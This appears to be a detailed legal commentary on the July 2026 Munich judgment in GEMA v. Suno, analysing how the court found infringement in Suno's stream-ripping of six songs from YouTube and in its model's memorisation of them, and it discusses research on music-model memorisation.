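# GEMA v. Suno, the Munich copyright ruling of July 2026 on training music AI

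## The parties, the six songs and what the court decided

*GEMA v. Suno* is a German copyright case about an AI system that generates songs. GEMA, the society that manages the rights of composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued the US company Suno over six well-known pop songs. In July 2026 Munich Regional Court I (2026) largely sided with GEMA. It found that Suno had infringed copyright by copying the songs in the United States to train its model, and by storing them inside that model on servers in Germany. It also found infringement in the offering of the model to German users and in the songs the model generated, in which the judges could recognise the originals. GEMA lost only its claim that Suno had "made available" the songs in the technical sense.

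German lawyers cite the decision as LG München I (2026). Its official label, *Endurteil*, is usually translated as "final judgment" and means only that this court has finished with the case. Higher courts can still overturn the first-instance ruling, and Suno said on the day it was issued that it was considering an appeal, according to King (2026) in the trade publication JUVE Patent.

### GEMA and Suno

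GEMA is a collecting society, an organisation that licenses and enforces copyrights on behalf of many rightsholders. A single songwriter can hardly negotiate with every broadcaster, concert hall and streaming service, so the society does it for all of them. In its statement on the ruling, *Court rules in favour of music creators*, GEMA says it has more than 100,000 members and represents over two million rightsholders worldwide.

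To avoid relying on its ordinary contracts alone in this lawsuit, GEMA signed supplementary agreements with the songs' writers and publishers between September 2024 and October 2025. These gave it the exclusive right to license the songs for AI training and for use in what AI systems generate. Where a writer could not sign, family or a former manager did. Frank Mertens, who co-wrote two of the songs, did not sign one. German law lets each co-author go to court alone to stop an infringement, so GEMA could still seek an injunction covering those two songs on behalf of his co-writers. It asked for damages only on the other four.

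Suno develops and runs a music generator of the same name. A user enters a prompt, which consists of lyrics or a description of the song, a style and a title. Within seconds the generator returns two finished audio recordings (the outputs), which the user can play, share or download. Suno released a first test version in July 2023, and the lawsuit concerns the later versions 3.5 and 4. Free users can make ten songs a day for non-commercial purposes. Subscribers get 500 songs a month for $10 or 2,000 for $30, and may use them commercially.

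More than 10 million people had used Suno's generator by May 2024, and it drew 2.21 million visitors that October. It has grown a good deal since. According to Music Business Worldwide's *GEMA vs. Suno* (2026), Suno reported 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue in February 2026, a few months after investors valued it at $2.45 billion.

### Compositions, recordings and the rights in them

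The law protects a pop song's composition, the music as written, separately from any recording of it. Kristina Bach wrote "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and Helene Fischer sang the version that most Germans know. Another singer who records the song needs permission to use Bach's composition, but needs permission to use Fischer's recording only if she copies from it.

GEMA sued only over the music in the compositions. It gave the court recordings of the six songs so that the judges could hear them, but claimed no rights in those recordings, and in December 2025 it made clear that the lyrics were also outside the case. Leaving them out made the evidence clearer. GEMA's staff and lawyers had obtained the disputed outputs by typing the original lyrics into Suno, along with the title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", so finding the same lyrics in an output showed very little. They had not entered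 any melodies, so a matching melody could not have been copied from the prompt.

An author's exclusive rights are uses of the work that other people may not make without permission. Two of them matter here:

- Reproduction is the making of a copy, in whole or in part and in any form.
- Communication to the public means transmitting a work, or giving access to it, to people who are not present where the transmission starts. Broadcasting is one example. Another is making available, where people can get at the work from a place and at a time they choose, as on a streaming service.

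Copyright law also has exceptions, which allow some uses without the author's permission. German lawyers also call them limitations, and in German law each has its own conditions. Suno invoked the exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis, and the one for temporary copies that arise in a technical process. American law has a more open-ended defence, fair use, which courts decide case by case by weighing four statutory factors.

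Much of German copyright law implements European Union directives, which set results that member states must achieve through their own statutes. A German court therefore applies the German Copyright Act, but it must interpret the Act in line with the relevant directive and follow the Court of Justice of the European Union on what that directive means. The InfoSoc Directive of 2001 governs reproduction and communication to the public. The text and data mining exception comes from the Copyright Directive of 2019.

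The German Act names several forms of communication to the public, but none of those GEMA relied on fitted what Suno was doing. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already held that the list is not exhaustive. Where the directive protects authors further than the named forms do, German courts recognise an "unnamed" right to fill the gap. The Munich judges applied that right both to the offering of the model and to its outputs.

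### The six songs

The published judgment shortens some of the writers' names to initials. With the names as King gives them, the songs are:

- "Atemlos durch die Nacht", by Kristina Bach
- "Daddy Cool", by Frank Farian, a hit for Boney M.
- "Rasputin", by Frank Farian, Fred Jay and George Reyam, also for Boney M.
- "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", both by Marian Gold, Bernhard Lloyd and Frank Mertens of the band Alphaville
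- the chorus of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5", by David Lubega (Bega's real name) and Christian Pletschacher

"Mambo No. 5" reworks an older piece by Pérez Prado, so GEMA limited its claim to the chorus, which Lubega and Pletschacher had added.

Suno's first defence was that copyright protected none of this music. Under EU law, a work must be its author's own intellectual creation, meaning that it must reflect free creative choices. In music, those choices can lie in the melody, rhythm, harmony, instrumentation or arrangement. Even a work made entirely of familiar elements can be protected if the combination is original. Very simple note sequences and stock rhythms remain free for everyone to use.

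The judges applied this test largely by ear. They listened to the songs in court and read opinions from experts hired by the two sides, but refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert. They said the relevant standard is the perception of people reasonably familiar with music, and they counted themselves among those people. In "Atemlos durch die Nacht" they pointed to a structure unusual for German *Schlager* pop, with four melodically distinct sections that keep building and a section after the chorus that outdoes the chorus. In "Daddy Cool" they pointed to the question-and-answer relationship between the verse and the chorus.

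Suno's strongest argument against protection concerned "Rasputin", parts of which resemble the Turkish folk tune "Kâtibim". The court agreed that the likeness is clear in the second riff of the introduction and in the second part of the verse. But the folk song has no chorus. The songwriters composed one and joined it to the similar verse, and the court found this combination original enough to protect the whole song. Suno also compared "Forever Young" with Pachelbel's Canon, but the court found no borrowing relevant to copyright.

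The court held that all six pieces were protected works. Even Suno's own expert had found some originality in passages of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool" and "Big in Japan".

### From the warning letter to the judgment

GEMA's lawyers sent Suno a warning letter on 17 January 2025, the usual first step in a German copyright dispute. GEMA sued four days later. According to GEMA, Suno had ignored repeated requests to take out a licence.

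On 21 October 2025, GEMA extended its suit to ask the court to prohibit copying for training. Suno objected, but the court allowed the extension because the original and new claims rested on much the same facts about how the model works and could be settled in a single trial. GEMA's earlier claims concerned acts in Germany, while the new one required the Munich court to judge what an American company had done in America.

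Even so, the evidence started at the other end. In DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026), Martin Senftleben, a professor of intellectual property law in Amsterdam, saw the novelty of the suit in GEMA's use of the generated songs to connect the training with harm to the market. (The same article mentions Modern Talking's "Cheri Cheri Lady" among the songs GEMA tried out on Suno. It is not one of the six.)

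The court originally scheduled the hearing for 26 January 2026. Suno then asked for the removal of the presiding judge, Elke Schwager, whose chamber had ruled for GEMA against OpenAI in November 2025. The motion failed, but Suno still had time to appeal, so the court postponed the hearing to 9 March, as Henneberg recounts in *GEMA VS. THE AI TITANS (SUNO.AI & OPENAI)* (2026). Henneberg attributes the motion to the OpenAI ruling, which is a plausible guess.

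At the hearing, the judges questioned a witness and played all the originals and the disputed outputs. They set judgment for 12 June and later moved it to 31 July for "internal administrative reasons", in Wieduwilt's translation (*GEMA vs Suno verdict pushed from June to July 31, 2026*, 2026).

### The four acts and the claim that failed

Copyright is territorial. When someone alleges an infringement in a particular country, that country's law determines whether there was one, even if the court is elsewhere. The Munich judges therefore had to determine where each of Suno's acts had happened.

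| Act | Place | Law applied | Right at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the songs to train the model | United States | US | Reproduction | Infringement; fair use defence rejected |
| Storing the songs in the trained model | Germany | German | Reproduction | Infringement; text and data mining exception rejected |
| Offering the model and the music generator | Germany | German | Communication to the public | Infringement of the unnamed right; making available rejected |
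| Generating the disputed outputs | Germany | German | Reproduction and communication to the public | Infringement of both rights; making available rejected |

Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls this the first European ruling that AI training entirely outside the EU can lead to German copyright liability. That fits the last three rows, where a model trained in America had effects in Germany. The court judged the training copies themselves under American law.

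The third finding in the table depends on the second, because offering the model gives the public access to the songs only if the model contains them. If an appeal court rejected the second finding, the third would be hard to defend. The fourth depends less on the second, because anyone can compare an output with the original by ear, whatever the model contains. But the court also relied on the stored songs when it held Suno responsible for the outputs.

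GEMA's failed claim concerned the third and fourth acts. It mainly argued that Suno had made the songs available, and pleaded the general right of communication to the public as a fallback. A work is made available only if people can access it at a time of their choosing, as they can on a streaming service. GEMA's testers had to submit the same prompt repeatedly: 4 times for "Mambo No. 5", 8 for "Rasputin", 12 for "Forever Young", 14 for "Daddy Cool", 124 for "Big in Japan" and 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". The court reasoned that a user who may need 176 attempts does not get the song when she wants it.

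GEMA could perhaps have avoided this. It told the court that other attempts had also produced infringing songs, and that it had chosen only the most striking result for each of the six. Suno disputed this in detail. GEMA had the burden of proof but never submitted the other results for these songs, only examples involving songs that were not part of the case, so the claim failed.

GEMA's fallback claim succeeded on the same facts. The judges held that, with 2.2 million visitors in a month, Suno reaches a public even if only one in four or one in 176 prompts yields something close to the original. There is some tension in the court's reasoning, because it explained why merely offering the model counts as communication by relying on an international treaty provision about putting works online for retrieval, and that provision also refers to access at a time the user chooses. Suno may well raise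 this on appeal. Losing its main claim changed little for GEMA in practice, because the court banned the same conduct under the fallback claim and ordered Suno to pay all the costs.

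## How Suno copied the songs from YouTube

The first of the four acts was copying the songs for training, and the two sides hardly disagreed about how it had happened. Suno accepted that its training data included the six songs and that it had taken them from YouTube, as Bristows also points out. GEMA and Suno disagreed about whether the law allowed Suno to get round the rolling cipher, a technical measure YouTube uses to stop people from downloading what they can stream for free.

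### From YouTube into the training data

According to the undisputed facts in LG München I's judgment, Suno trained its model on millions of complete recordings. It obtained the six songs by stream-ripping, which means saving a permanent copy of something that a platform offers only for streaming. When GEMA demanded to know whether Suno had used physical sources as well as online ones, Suno answered that it had taken these songs only from YouTube, between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2024.

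A generator that takes written instructions also has to learn which words go with which sounds. Suno therefore collected metadata on the songs, such as titles, genres and lyrics, from websites that offered it freely to the public. It combined this metadata with the audio files in what the judgment calls "bundles". GEMA's prompts later gave the generator the same kinds of information that Suno had used to label the recordings.

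Suno made many further copies from each download. It converted and reformatted the files, extracted features from them and made spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time. It prepared separate datasets for training the model, checking its progress and testing it, and kept backups. It also turned the data into tokens, small units made up only of numbers. Applying American law, Munich Regional Court I counted the conversions and backups as separate copies, whether Suno had made them from the original file or from another copy. Because a recording contains the composition, Suno also copied the music GEMA represents whenever it copied the audio.

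Suno said it needed whole recordings because a model cannot learn from excerpts how musical form unfolds over several minutes or how the conventions of a genre appear. This is plausible, since ten seconds of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" don't reveal how the whole song builds. The court listed the point among the undisputed facts. In its reasons on fair use, however, it held that Suno had explained only why it needed complete recordings in general, not why it needed these six songs. It is very hard to show that a particular song is necessary, because a developer with millions of recordings could leave out almost any one of them without harming the model.

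### What Suno admitted

A German civil court accepts as true what neither side disputes. This rule helped GEMA a great deal, because GEMA could not inspect Suno's dataset, and German procedure has no equivalent of American discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents before trial. Without Suno's admissions, GEMA would have had to infer from the generated songs that Suno had trained on the originals, and would have struggled to show how Suno had obtained them.

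Suno probably had reasons to be open about how it copied the songs. Its need for whole recordings supported its fair use defence. Naming YouTube as the only source let it argue that neither GEMA nor the songwriters had stated any restriction on use there, which mattered for the text and data mining exception.

Suno conceded little beyond having acquired the songs. It denied that the model contained them, that it had known the model stored them, and that the outputs were similar enough to the originals to infringe. Another developer may not even admit to the training. A songwriter whose music a model has learned from, but does not reproduce recognisably, would then have neither an admission nor a recognisable output to use as evidence in court.

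### How the rolling cipher works

Every song on YouTube has two web addresses. The visible one leads to the page where people can play the song. The other, which ordinary users never see, leads to the stored audio or video file. YouTube generates this second address with a complex algorithm, called a "rolling cipher" because YouTube changes it frequently. A downloading program built for one version of the algorithm may stop working after the next change.

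YouTube cannot hide the file completely, because a browser has to reach it to play the song. A stream-ripping program finds the file's hidden address, much as YouTube's own player does, and saves the file.

A user can even download the audio by hand. The web host Uberspace described the method in a Hamburg lawsuit, according to *Hamburg Higher Regional Court*, an article on the German technology news site heise online. The user plays the video in Firefox, opens the browser's web developer tools and filters the data for "audio". She then copies the first address containing the word "videoplayback", shortens it, and can save the audio file it leads to. She needs no password. Much of the legal dispute comes from the fact that the cipher obstructs people whom YouTube already allows to listen to the song.

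### The cipher under German law

Section 95a of the German Copyright Act forbids people to bypass an "effective" technical measure without the rightsholder's consent if they know or should know that doing so enables access to a protected work or its use. The section covers measures that control either copying or access, so Suno's main argument, that the cipher controls only copying, is weak against section 95a itself.

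But GEMA did not sue Suno for breaking section 95a. The Munich judges addressed the section while considering the text and data mining exception, which requires lawful access to the work. They accepted that anyone can listen to the songs on YouTube, but said the cipher is there to stop people from going beyond listening and viewing. They said Suno had gained access to the downloads unlawfully by circumventing it.

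Suno also argued that a measure it had circumvented could hardly be effective. The judges replied that if measures worked perfectly, a law against circumventing them would be unnecessary. That is a good answer, but it leaves open how weak a measure can be before the law stops protecting it.

The Hamburg Higher Regional Court had addressed this in its Uberspace ruling of 21 November 2024 (5 U 54/23). Uberspace hosted the website of youtube-dl, a free program that people use mainly to download from YouTube. Record labels sued over recordings by Mia, Wincent Weiss and Robin Schulz, according to heise online's *OLG Hamburg*. Uberspace argued that the Firefox method proved the cipher protected nothing. The court considered what an average user could do and found the method too complicated. It made no difference that other programs could also download from YouTube.

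By that standard, Suno's success in copying the songs doesn't matter, because a company that builds AI models is not an average user. The Hamburg judges also held that people who use youtube-dl act in bad faith, because they have to follow instructions through several steps and must conclude from this that they are circumventing some protection. A software company would find it difficult to claim that it hadn't realized this. Uberspace objected that journalists and activists use such tools to archive videos that might disappear. The judges thought this irrelevant because people had used the tools primarily to circumvent protection.

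Hamburg's lower court had regarded the cipher as effective since 2017. The higher court dismissed Uberspace's appeal in full and did not allow a further appeal on points of law, according to the German music industry association BVMI in *Urteil des Hanseatischen Oberlandesgerichts* (2024). The Hamburg court's rulings do not bind courts in Munich, but the Munich judges followed its decision and added little analysis of their own. They judged Suno's downloads under American law, but did not discuss at that point why a German provision should decide whether Suno had lawful access to the songs when it downloaded them.

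### The cipher under American law

The distinction between access and copying matters much more in the United States. Section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), forbids circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. It does not forbid circumventing a measure that only controls copying, although it bans the trade in tools for doing so. The usual explanation is that a general ban on circumventing copy controls would also block copying that fair use permits.

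Suno argued that the cipher controls only copying, since anyone can play the songs. The Munich judges rejected this in their own reasoning. They said a measure can control access without always preventing it, because otherwise the statute would protect only measures that nobody could defeat. They added that rightsholders can control both access and copying, citing an American appeals court's 2011 decision in *MDY v. Blizzard*.

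Neither point fully answers Suno's objection that people on YouTube already have access when they press play. The fact that a measure *can* control access does not show that this one does. One possible reply is that YouTube lets people hear a song without giving them access to the file. Lawyers have made this argument in American litigation over stream-ripping, and I think it is the better one for GEMA's side, but the Munich judges relied mainly on precedent.

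They wrote that American courts had repeatedly found the cipher to be an access control, and cited three cases. This makes the law sound more settled than it is:

- In the oldest, *UMG v. Kurbanov* (2021), record companies had sued a man who ran stream-ripping sites. He had stopped defending himself, so the court did not have to decide between two worked-out arguments.
- Yout, a company with its own stream-ripping service, had asked for a declaration that its software was legal. The US District Court for the District of Connecticut, in *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc.* (2022), dismissed the suit, and Yout appealed.
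- In *Cordova v. Huneault* (January 2026), a Californian court let a claim over the cipher go forward although the videos were open to the public. At that stage a judge asks only whether the claimant's allegations, if true, would be enough.

The legal publisher Chambers, in *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*, describes the recent cases more cautiously: several courts have found such allegations sufficient but postponed a final decision. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *This Week in the “DMCA Eating Copyright Law”* (2026), criticises the *Cordova* ruling for treating it as obvious that a publicly available video can still be behind an access control. The post also warns that small early rulings like this could make a bad reading of the law look normal.

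GitHub, where many software developers publish their code, supported Yout on appeal. It argued that YouTube's decision not to offer a download button affects how people experience a video but does not restrict their access to it, as TorrentFreak reported in *RIAA Counters Yout.com Stream-Ripper Brief at U.S. Court of Appeal* (2023). GitHub feared that the lower court's reasoning could expose the makers of ordinary browser extensions to prosecution. The record companies' association replied that translation and accessibility tools are unlikely to interfere with the mechanism that protects the files.

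The dispute over the cipher mattered less to GEMA's case than the length of the argument suggests. GEMA was suing over the copies, which infringe American copyright unless fair use covers them, however Suno obtained the songs. The judges considered the cipher under the first fair use factor, but said that this factor already counted against Suno without it. They also had other grounds under German law for refusing the text and data mining exception. An appeal court could therefore disagree with them about the cipher and still uphold both results.

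The cipher did affect how the judges saw Suno's conduct. They compared the origin of the songs with that of the books in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, two American cases in which AI developers had downloaded from pirate collections. The comparison holds only in part, because pirate collections offer books without any right to do so, while YouTube is a licensed platform. The judges were also inconsistent about Suno's state of mind. When discussing fair use, they left open whether Suno had broken section 1201 deliberately or through an honest mistake about the law. Later, when explaining why an injunction was fair, they wrote that Suno had broken it knowingly.

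Suno has used the same defence in Massachusetts, where record companies wanted to add a stream-ripping claim to their lawsuit. The judge allowed them to add it on 18 August 2026 (*Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno*, 2026).

YouTube video makers have brought similar claims against other AI developers. One of them, Ted Entertainment, is leading a proposed class action against the chipmaker Nvidia. Much like Suno, Nvidia argues that YouTube places no access control on its videos, according to *Ted Entmt Inc. v. NVIDIA* on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. At a hearing on 23 July 2026, the judge pressed the video makers on whether their case was really about copyright infringement rather than access. Miller (2026), who covered the hearing for the legal news service MLex, thinks the decision could affect a wave of lawsuits over YouTube videos in AI training.

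## How the court found that Suno's model had memorised the songs

Suno admitted training its model on the six songs, but denied that the trained model still contained them. Training may leave a model with only general patterns, such as which chords usually follow one another in disco, or with so much of a particular song that the model can reproduce it recognisably. Computer scientists call the second outcome memorisation. The Munich judges treated whether it had happened as a question of fact, separate from whether a memorised song is legally a copy. They used six generated recordings to infer what was in the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model generates. Nobody examined the weights themselves.

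### How the model makes a song

Before training, Suno turned its recordings into tokens. Munich Regional Court I describes this as cutting the audio into pieces of about 10 to 50 milliseconds and recording a few properties of each, such as loudness, timbre, brightness and whether it contains a voice. A four-minute song yields between 4,800 and 24,000 pieces. A step called quantisation discards finer detail by design.

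Suno's system contains two kinds of neural network, a transformer and a diffusion model. The transformer builds a sequence one token at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step selects one. Always selecting the most probable token would produce the same sequence each time for a given prompt, while drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities produces varied results.

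In training, the diffusion model receives audio to which Suno has added noise, and learns to estimate how much of the signal is noise. When used, it estimates the noise, subtracts part of it and repeats this until little noise is left.

The calculations inside both networks are deterministic, so the same input and weights always give the same result. According to the judges, the only random step is the selection of a token. Two different songs from one prompt therefore come from the same weights and probabilities. Diffusion generators usually also start from random noise, which the judges did not discuss.

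Suno started with random weights and adjusted them over many training cycles. Both sides agreed that the finished model contains no audio files. They disagreed about whether the weights make an existing song probable enough that the generator will sometimes produce it when someone enters its lyrics.

### GEMA's test

GEMA's testers specified only the lyrics, title and style of each song, leaving the melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement open. The 338 prompts for the six songs should have produced 676 recordings, at two per prompt.

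| Song | Style entered | Identical prompts | Recordings | Filed in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager | 176 | 352 | 1 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 | 1 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk | 14 | 28 | 1 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 | 1 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| "Mambo No. 5" | Latino Pop | 4 | 8 | 1 |

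GEMA filed only the most striking recording of each song. It had sent Suno 3,779 prompts, but the judges disregarded the 3,441 that concerned songs outside the case.

### From the recordings to the weights

The court's argument has four steps:

1. Suno trained the model on the six songs.
2. The music of each song is clearly recognisable in the recording GEMA filed.
3. The prompts did not supply that music, because lyrics, a title and a genre leave the melody open.
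4. The recordings are too long and complex, and match the originals too extensively, for chance to explain them.

The judges concluded that the music must have come from the model's weights. German civil judges must be convinced that a disputed fact is true, but they do not need scientific certainty.

The court found that Suno's model had memorised the songs, by which it meant that the weights contained at least part of each song's content, beyond patterns and correlations. GEMA had claimed more, that the model contained the songs completely and unchanged.

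Suno argued for a stricter test of memorisation. It said GEMA had shown no exact copy of any training data, only "memorisation effects", meaning outputs that resemble training data but prove nothing about what the model stores. It added that tokenisation loses information, so nobody could reconstruct any part of a recording exactly. The judges answered that quantisation mainly drops what people can hardly hear. They also noted that, for image generators, researchers accept a very small difference between the pixels of two pictures as proof of memorisation. They took this from Nicholas Carlini's essay *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (2025), which Suno had filed.

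The court was right about the lost detail. Suno's product works only because the tokens keep enough information to make music that people want to hear, and a melody is one of the easiest parts of a recording to keep.

### Whether the lyrics dictate the tune

Suno mainly replied that GEMA's prompts had narrowed the model's search, because a text's syllable count and stresses necessarily dictate the melody's rhythm and contour. The judges accepted that words influence which notes are long and where the stresses fall. But words do not determine pitches, intervals, chords or tempo, and the same text can become a slow ballad or a fast dance track. Congregations, for example, sing the same hymn to different tunes.

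A study of another song generator also suggests that a lyric's syllables and stresses don't dictate its tune. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave ACE-Step 1.5, whose weights are public, the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs by 100 artists. A program that recognises cover versions then ranked all 2,000 originals by their similarity to each generated song. The right original reached the top ten in 2.2% of cases when the generator had only the lyrics, and in 5.5% when it also wrote itself a description and chose a tempo and key. Random ranking would give 0.5%. If the lyrics dictated the tune, the original should have reached the top ten much more often. However, the program may have missed some likenesses, and ACE-Step's developers have not documented which songs they trained it on.

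Suno's argument is more plausible as a claim about its own model. GEMA's testers entered almost exactly the labels that Suno had attached to the song for training. Such a prompt points to one song far more strongly than "a cheerful disco track" would. Carlini reports that researchers similarly recover a language model's training text much more easily with 500 words of its context than with 50. The judges' description of GEMA's prompts as "simple" and "open-ended" understates how specific they were.

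But a label can bring back a melody only if training has linked the two in the model's weights. Suno came close to saying this when it told the court that its training data could contain several versions of a work, which would strengthen the learned links between the lyrics or title and the music's key and rhythm. A user who then entered those details, especially rare ones, would get music with mostly similar properties. Suno offered this as an alternative to memorisation, but the judges cited it when explaining how memorisation arises. If the similar properties include the tune, it is hard to see how the two differ.

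### Sound-alike lyrics

The judges also relied on *Bob's Confetti* (Roh, Novack and colleagues, 2025), a study of Suno's generator. Suno was by then refusing well-known English lyrics, so the researchers replaced the words with similar-sounding nonsense. For example, "mom's spaghetti" in Eminem's "Lose Yourself" became "Bob's confetti". They compared the resulting songs with songs made from random words and from paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed the sound. An audio-processing AI model scored each song's similarity to the original from 0 to 1.

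| Lyrics entered into Suno | Melody | Rhythm | Harmony | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words (6 recordings) | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Paraphrases (8 recordings) | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Sound-alikes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The rhythm scores fit Suno's explanation quite well, since words with the same syllables and stresses tend to produce the same rhythm, but the melody and harmony scores don't. Even paraphrases with different syllable counts produced a melody score of 0.60, which is hard to explain if the original tune came from the syllables. This is weak evidence at most, because it comes from only eight recordings from four songs.

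The figure of 0.91 also overstates how well the method works overall. Roh and colleagues list results for 11 songs, and the same three measures average about 0.76 across all of them. The melody scores run from 0.43 for Sabrina Carpenter's "Espresso" to 0.93 for Psy's "Gentleman". Some of the highest scores belong to Korean songs whose rewritten lyrics sounded almost the same as the originals. Three of the 11 are rap songs, where a high melody score means less than it would for "Forever Young". Still, even the weakest results are well above those for random words.

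A smaller experiment came closest to GEMA's test. Suno's filter did not block Chinese lyrics, so the researchers could enter the original words of two Cantonese songs, one by the band Beyond and one by Eason Chan. The melody scores were 0.99 and 0.90. The judges concluded from this study that Suno's model was "particularly" prone to memorisation. This conclusion goes too far, because the researchers tested only one other song generator, the open model YuE.

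The scores warrant some caution. The scoring model distinguished related songs from unrelated ones, giving generated songs 65 to 92 points out of 100 against their own originals and 12 to 30 against other songs. But the 15 people in the listening test heard music from YuE, not Suno. The researchers also used automatic measures from a toolkit called MiRA, and report that two of these measures agreed well with the listeners. *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026) cautions that nobody had yet validated MiRA against human judgments across several musical attributes.

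One of the two measures, CLAP, did badly in an audit of a different generator. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, searched the training data of their own licensed model for matches with 994 generated instrument parts. Two programs built to recognise different versions of a work led them to the only reproduced recording that nobody had supplied as input, which CLAP missed. CLAP flagged 56 generated parts, but human listeners judged 55 of them unrelated to the supposed match.

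Some evidence about Suno comes from prompts that contained no lyrics. In 2024 the composer Ed Newton-Rex gave Suno and its competitor Udio prompts that described famous songs without naming them. One asked for a 70s pop song about dancing queens by a Swedish band that rhymes with "Fabba". According to *The Artist is Present* (2025), the result followed the melodic contour of ABBA's chorus and contained the words "we can jive". ABBA's lyrics were not in the prompt, so their syllables cannot explain the resemblance. But this is only one example, and Newton-Rex may have left out less striking results.

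### Chance and GEMA's selection

The judges also ruled out chance as the explanation for GEMA's recordings, although Suno had never argued it. In the German text of LG München I's judgment, they mistakenly exclude chance as the cause of the reproduction of the *lyrics* ("Wiedergabe der Liedtexte"). GEMA's testers had typed the lyrics in, so the judges must have meant the music.

Suno complained that GEMA had provoked the results with thousands of complex prompts over several months. The judges called this "simply false", since only 338 prompts concerned the six songs. They added that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because every run starts from the same input and weights.

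That is correct, but GEMA chose the best of 352 recordings afterwards, and the more recordings someone makes, the more likely it is that at least one will resemble the original by accident. If the probability of this is *p* for a single recording, it is at most *n* times *p* for a set of *n* recordings. GEMA's selection could therefore have made an accidental match up to 352 times as likely for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and up to eight times as likely for "Mambo No. 5".

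The number of attempts matters a great deal for a short, common phrase and very little for a long melody. Suppose a melody has 20 notes and that after each note only three others would sound plausible. From a given first note there are 3 to the power of 19 possible melodies, or about 1.2 billion. Even with 352 attempts, the chance of hitting a particular one is about one in 3.3 million. A chance match is more likely than this in practice, because some melodies are much more common than others and a listener will accept a near match. But it would have to be far more likely still for chance to be a good explanation of a likeness that runs through a verse and a chorus. How closely the six recordings match the songs, note by note, therefore matters more than how many attempts GEMA made.

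The figures are also weak evidence of how often Suno's generator reproduces a song. GEMA filed one recording out of 352 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", so the success rate was at least 0.3%, if that recording counts as a success. The rate may have been much higher, but the court never received the other recordings. The figures don't show that GEMA needed 176 attempts either, because its testers might have got the best recording on the third attempt and carried on. For the same reason, the table doesn't show that the model had memorised "Mambo No. 5" more thoroughly than "Big in Japan".

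Carlini describes a similar mistake in an American case about image generators. He and his colleagues generated 500 pictures for each of 350,000 training images, 175 million in all, and found 109 near-copies of training images. A court filing presented this as 109 out of 175 million. Carlini objects that the total should be 350,000, and that even that comparison is misleading because the team was looking for privacy leaks and might have found many more copies with a different search.

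The low rate of matches counted against GEMA on its claim that Suno had made the songs available, but the judges held that one matching recording per song was enough to show memorisation. Their reasoning is sound, because a model that contained nothing of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" might produce a long match only once in many millions of recordings. If a match turns up once in 352, something in the weights has made it far more likely.

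Researchers have argued this way since the first studies of language models. The 2021 paper by Carlini and colleagues that made the subject widely known examined GPT-2, a small forerunner of ChatGPT. The team gave the model no meaningful input, collected what it generated and checked 1,800 suspicious passages by hand. About 600 were word-for-word training text, which could not plausibly be due to chance. In his later essay, Carlini makes the same point about an image generator that, when given the name "Ann Graham Lotz", returns a picture of her from its training data. The only possible explanation, he writes, is that the model has stored the picture somewhere.

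Suno had filed Carlini's essay for its warnings. In it, he tells lawyers that his team prompted models in the way most likely to expose private data, and that the memorisation rates it found have no bearing on copyright. He advises lawyers to study the model at issue in their case. GEMA had done so, which means the essay that Suno filed supports GEMA's approach.

### Whether the weights are large enough

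Suno also argued that the model could not contain the songs because its weights have too little storage space for even 1% of the training data. It asked why, if the model did contain a few songs, they would be these six.

The first part doesn't rule out that the model memorised thousands of recordings. Suno trained on millions. If there were only two million, 1% would be 20,000, so a limit somewhat below 1% would still be in the thousands. The six songs would make up 0.0003% of the data. The judges called the argument irrelevant because GEMA had never claimed that the model stored everything.

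They could have added that the calculation is about recordings, while GEMA claimed rights only in the compositions. Suno spoke of storing its training data exactly or almost exactly, and that data consisted of recordings. Four minutes of stereo sound at CD quality take up about 40 megabytes. The notes of the same song often fit into a few tens of kilobytes in MIDI, the format that electronic instruments use, which is roughly a thousandth as much. A model that has learned from millions of songs how a disco bass or a synthesiser sounds would not have to store those sounds again for every song.

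The judges held that GEMA did not have to explain why the model had memorised these six songs. Repetition is a likely reason. Carlini and colleagues found that language models memorise more of a text the more often it occurs in the training data, and YouTube has many uploads, remixes and cover versions of hits like "Daddy Cool". GEMA also picked the six from a larger number of songs it had tried. The judgment does not give the number of songs behind the other 3,441 prompts, or the number that failed to produce anything recognisable. The six songs show that Suno's model can memorise a hit, but not how much of GEMA's repertoire it has memorised.

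This figure is unknown for most music generators. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) notes that few developers measure memorisation, although they could. It reports that one type of audio generator memorises more when its training set is smaller. If that holds for Suno, its huge dataset should keep memorisation low on average, but that would do little to stop the model memorising songs that appear in the dataset many times.

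### The missing control and the refused expert

An experiment could settle whether the songs appear in the output because the model's weights memorised them. Suno would retrain the same model without the six songs or any cover, remix or live version of them, then enter GEMA's 338 prompts. Listeners would try to recognise the originals in recordings from both models, without knowing which model had made which. Memorisation could not be the cause if they recognised the songs about as often in the new recordings, but it would be the only explanation left if the songs disappeared.

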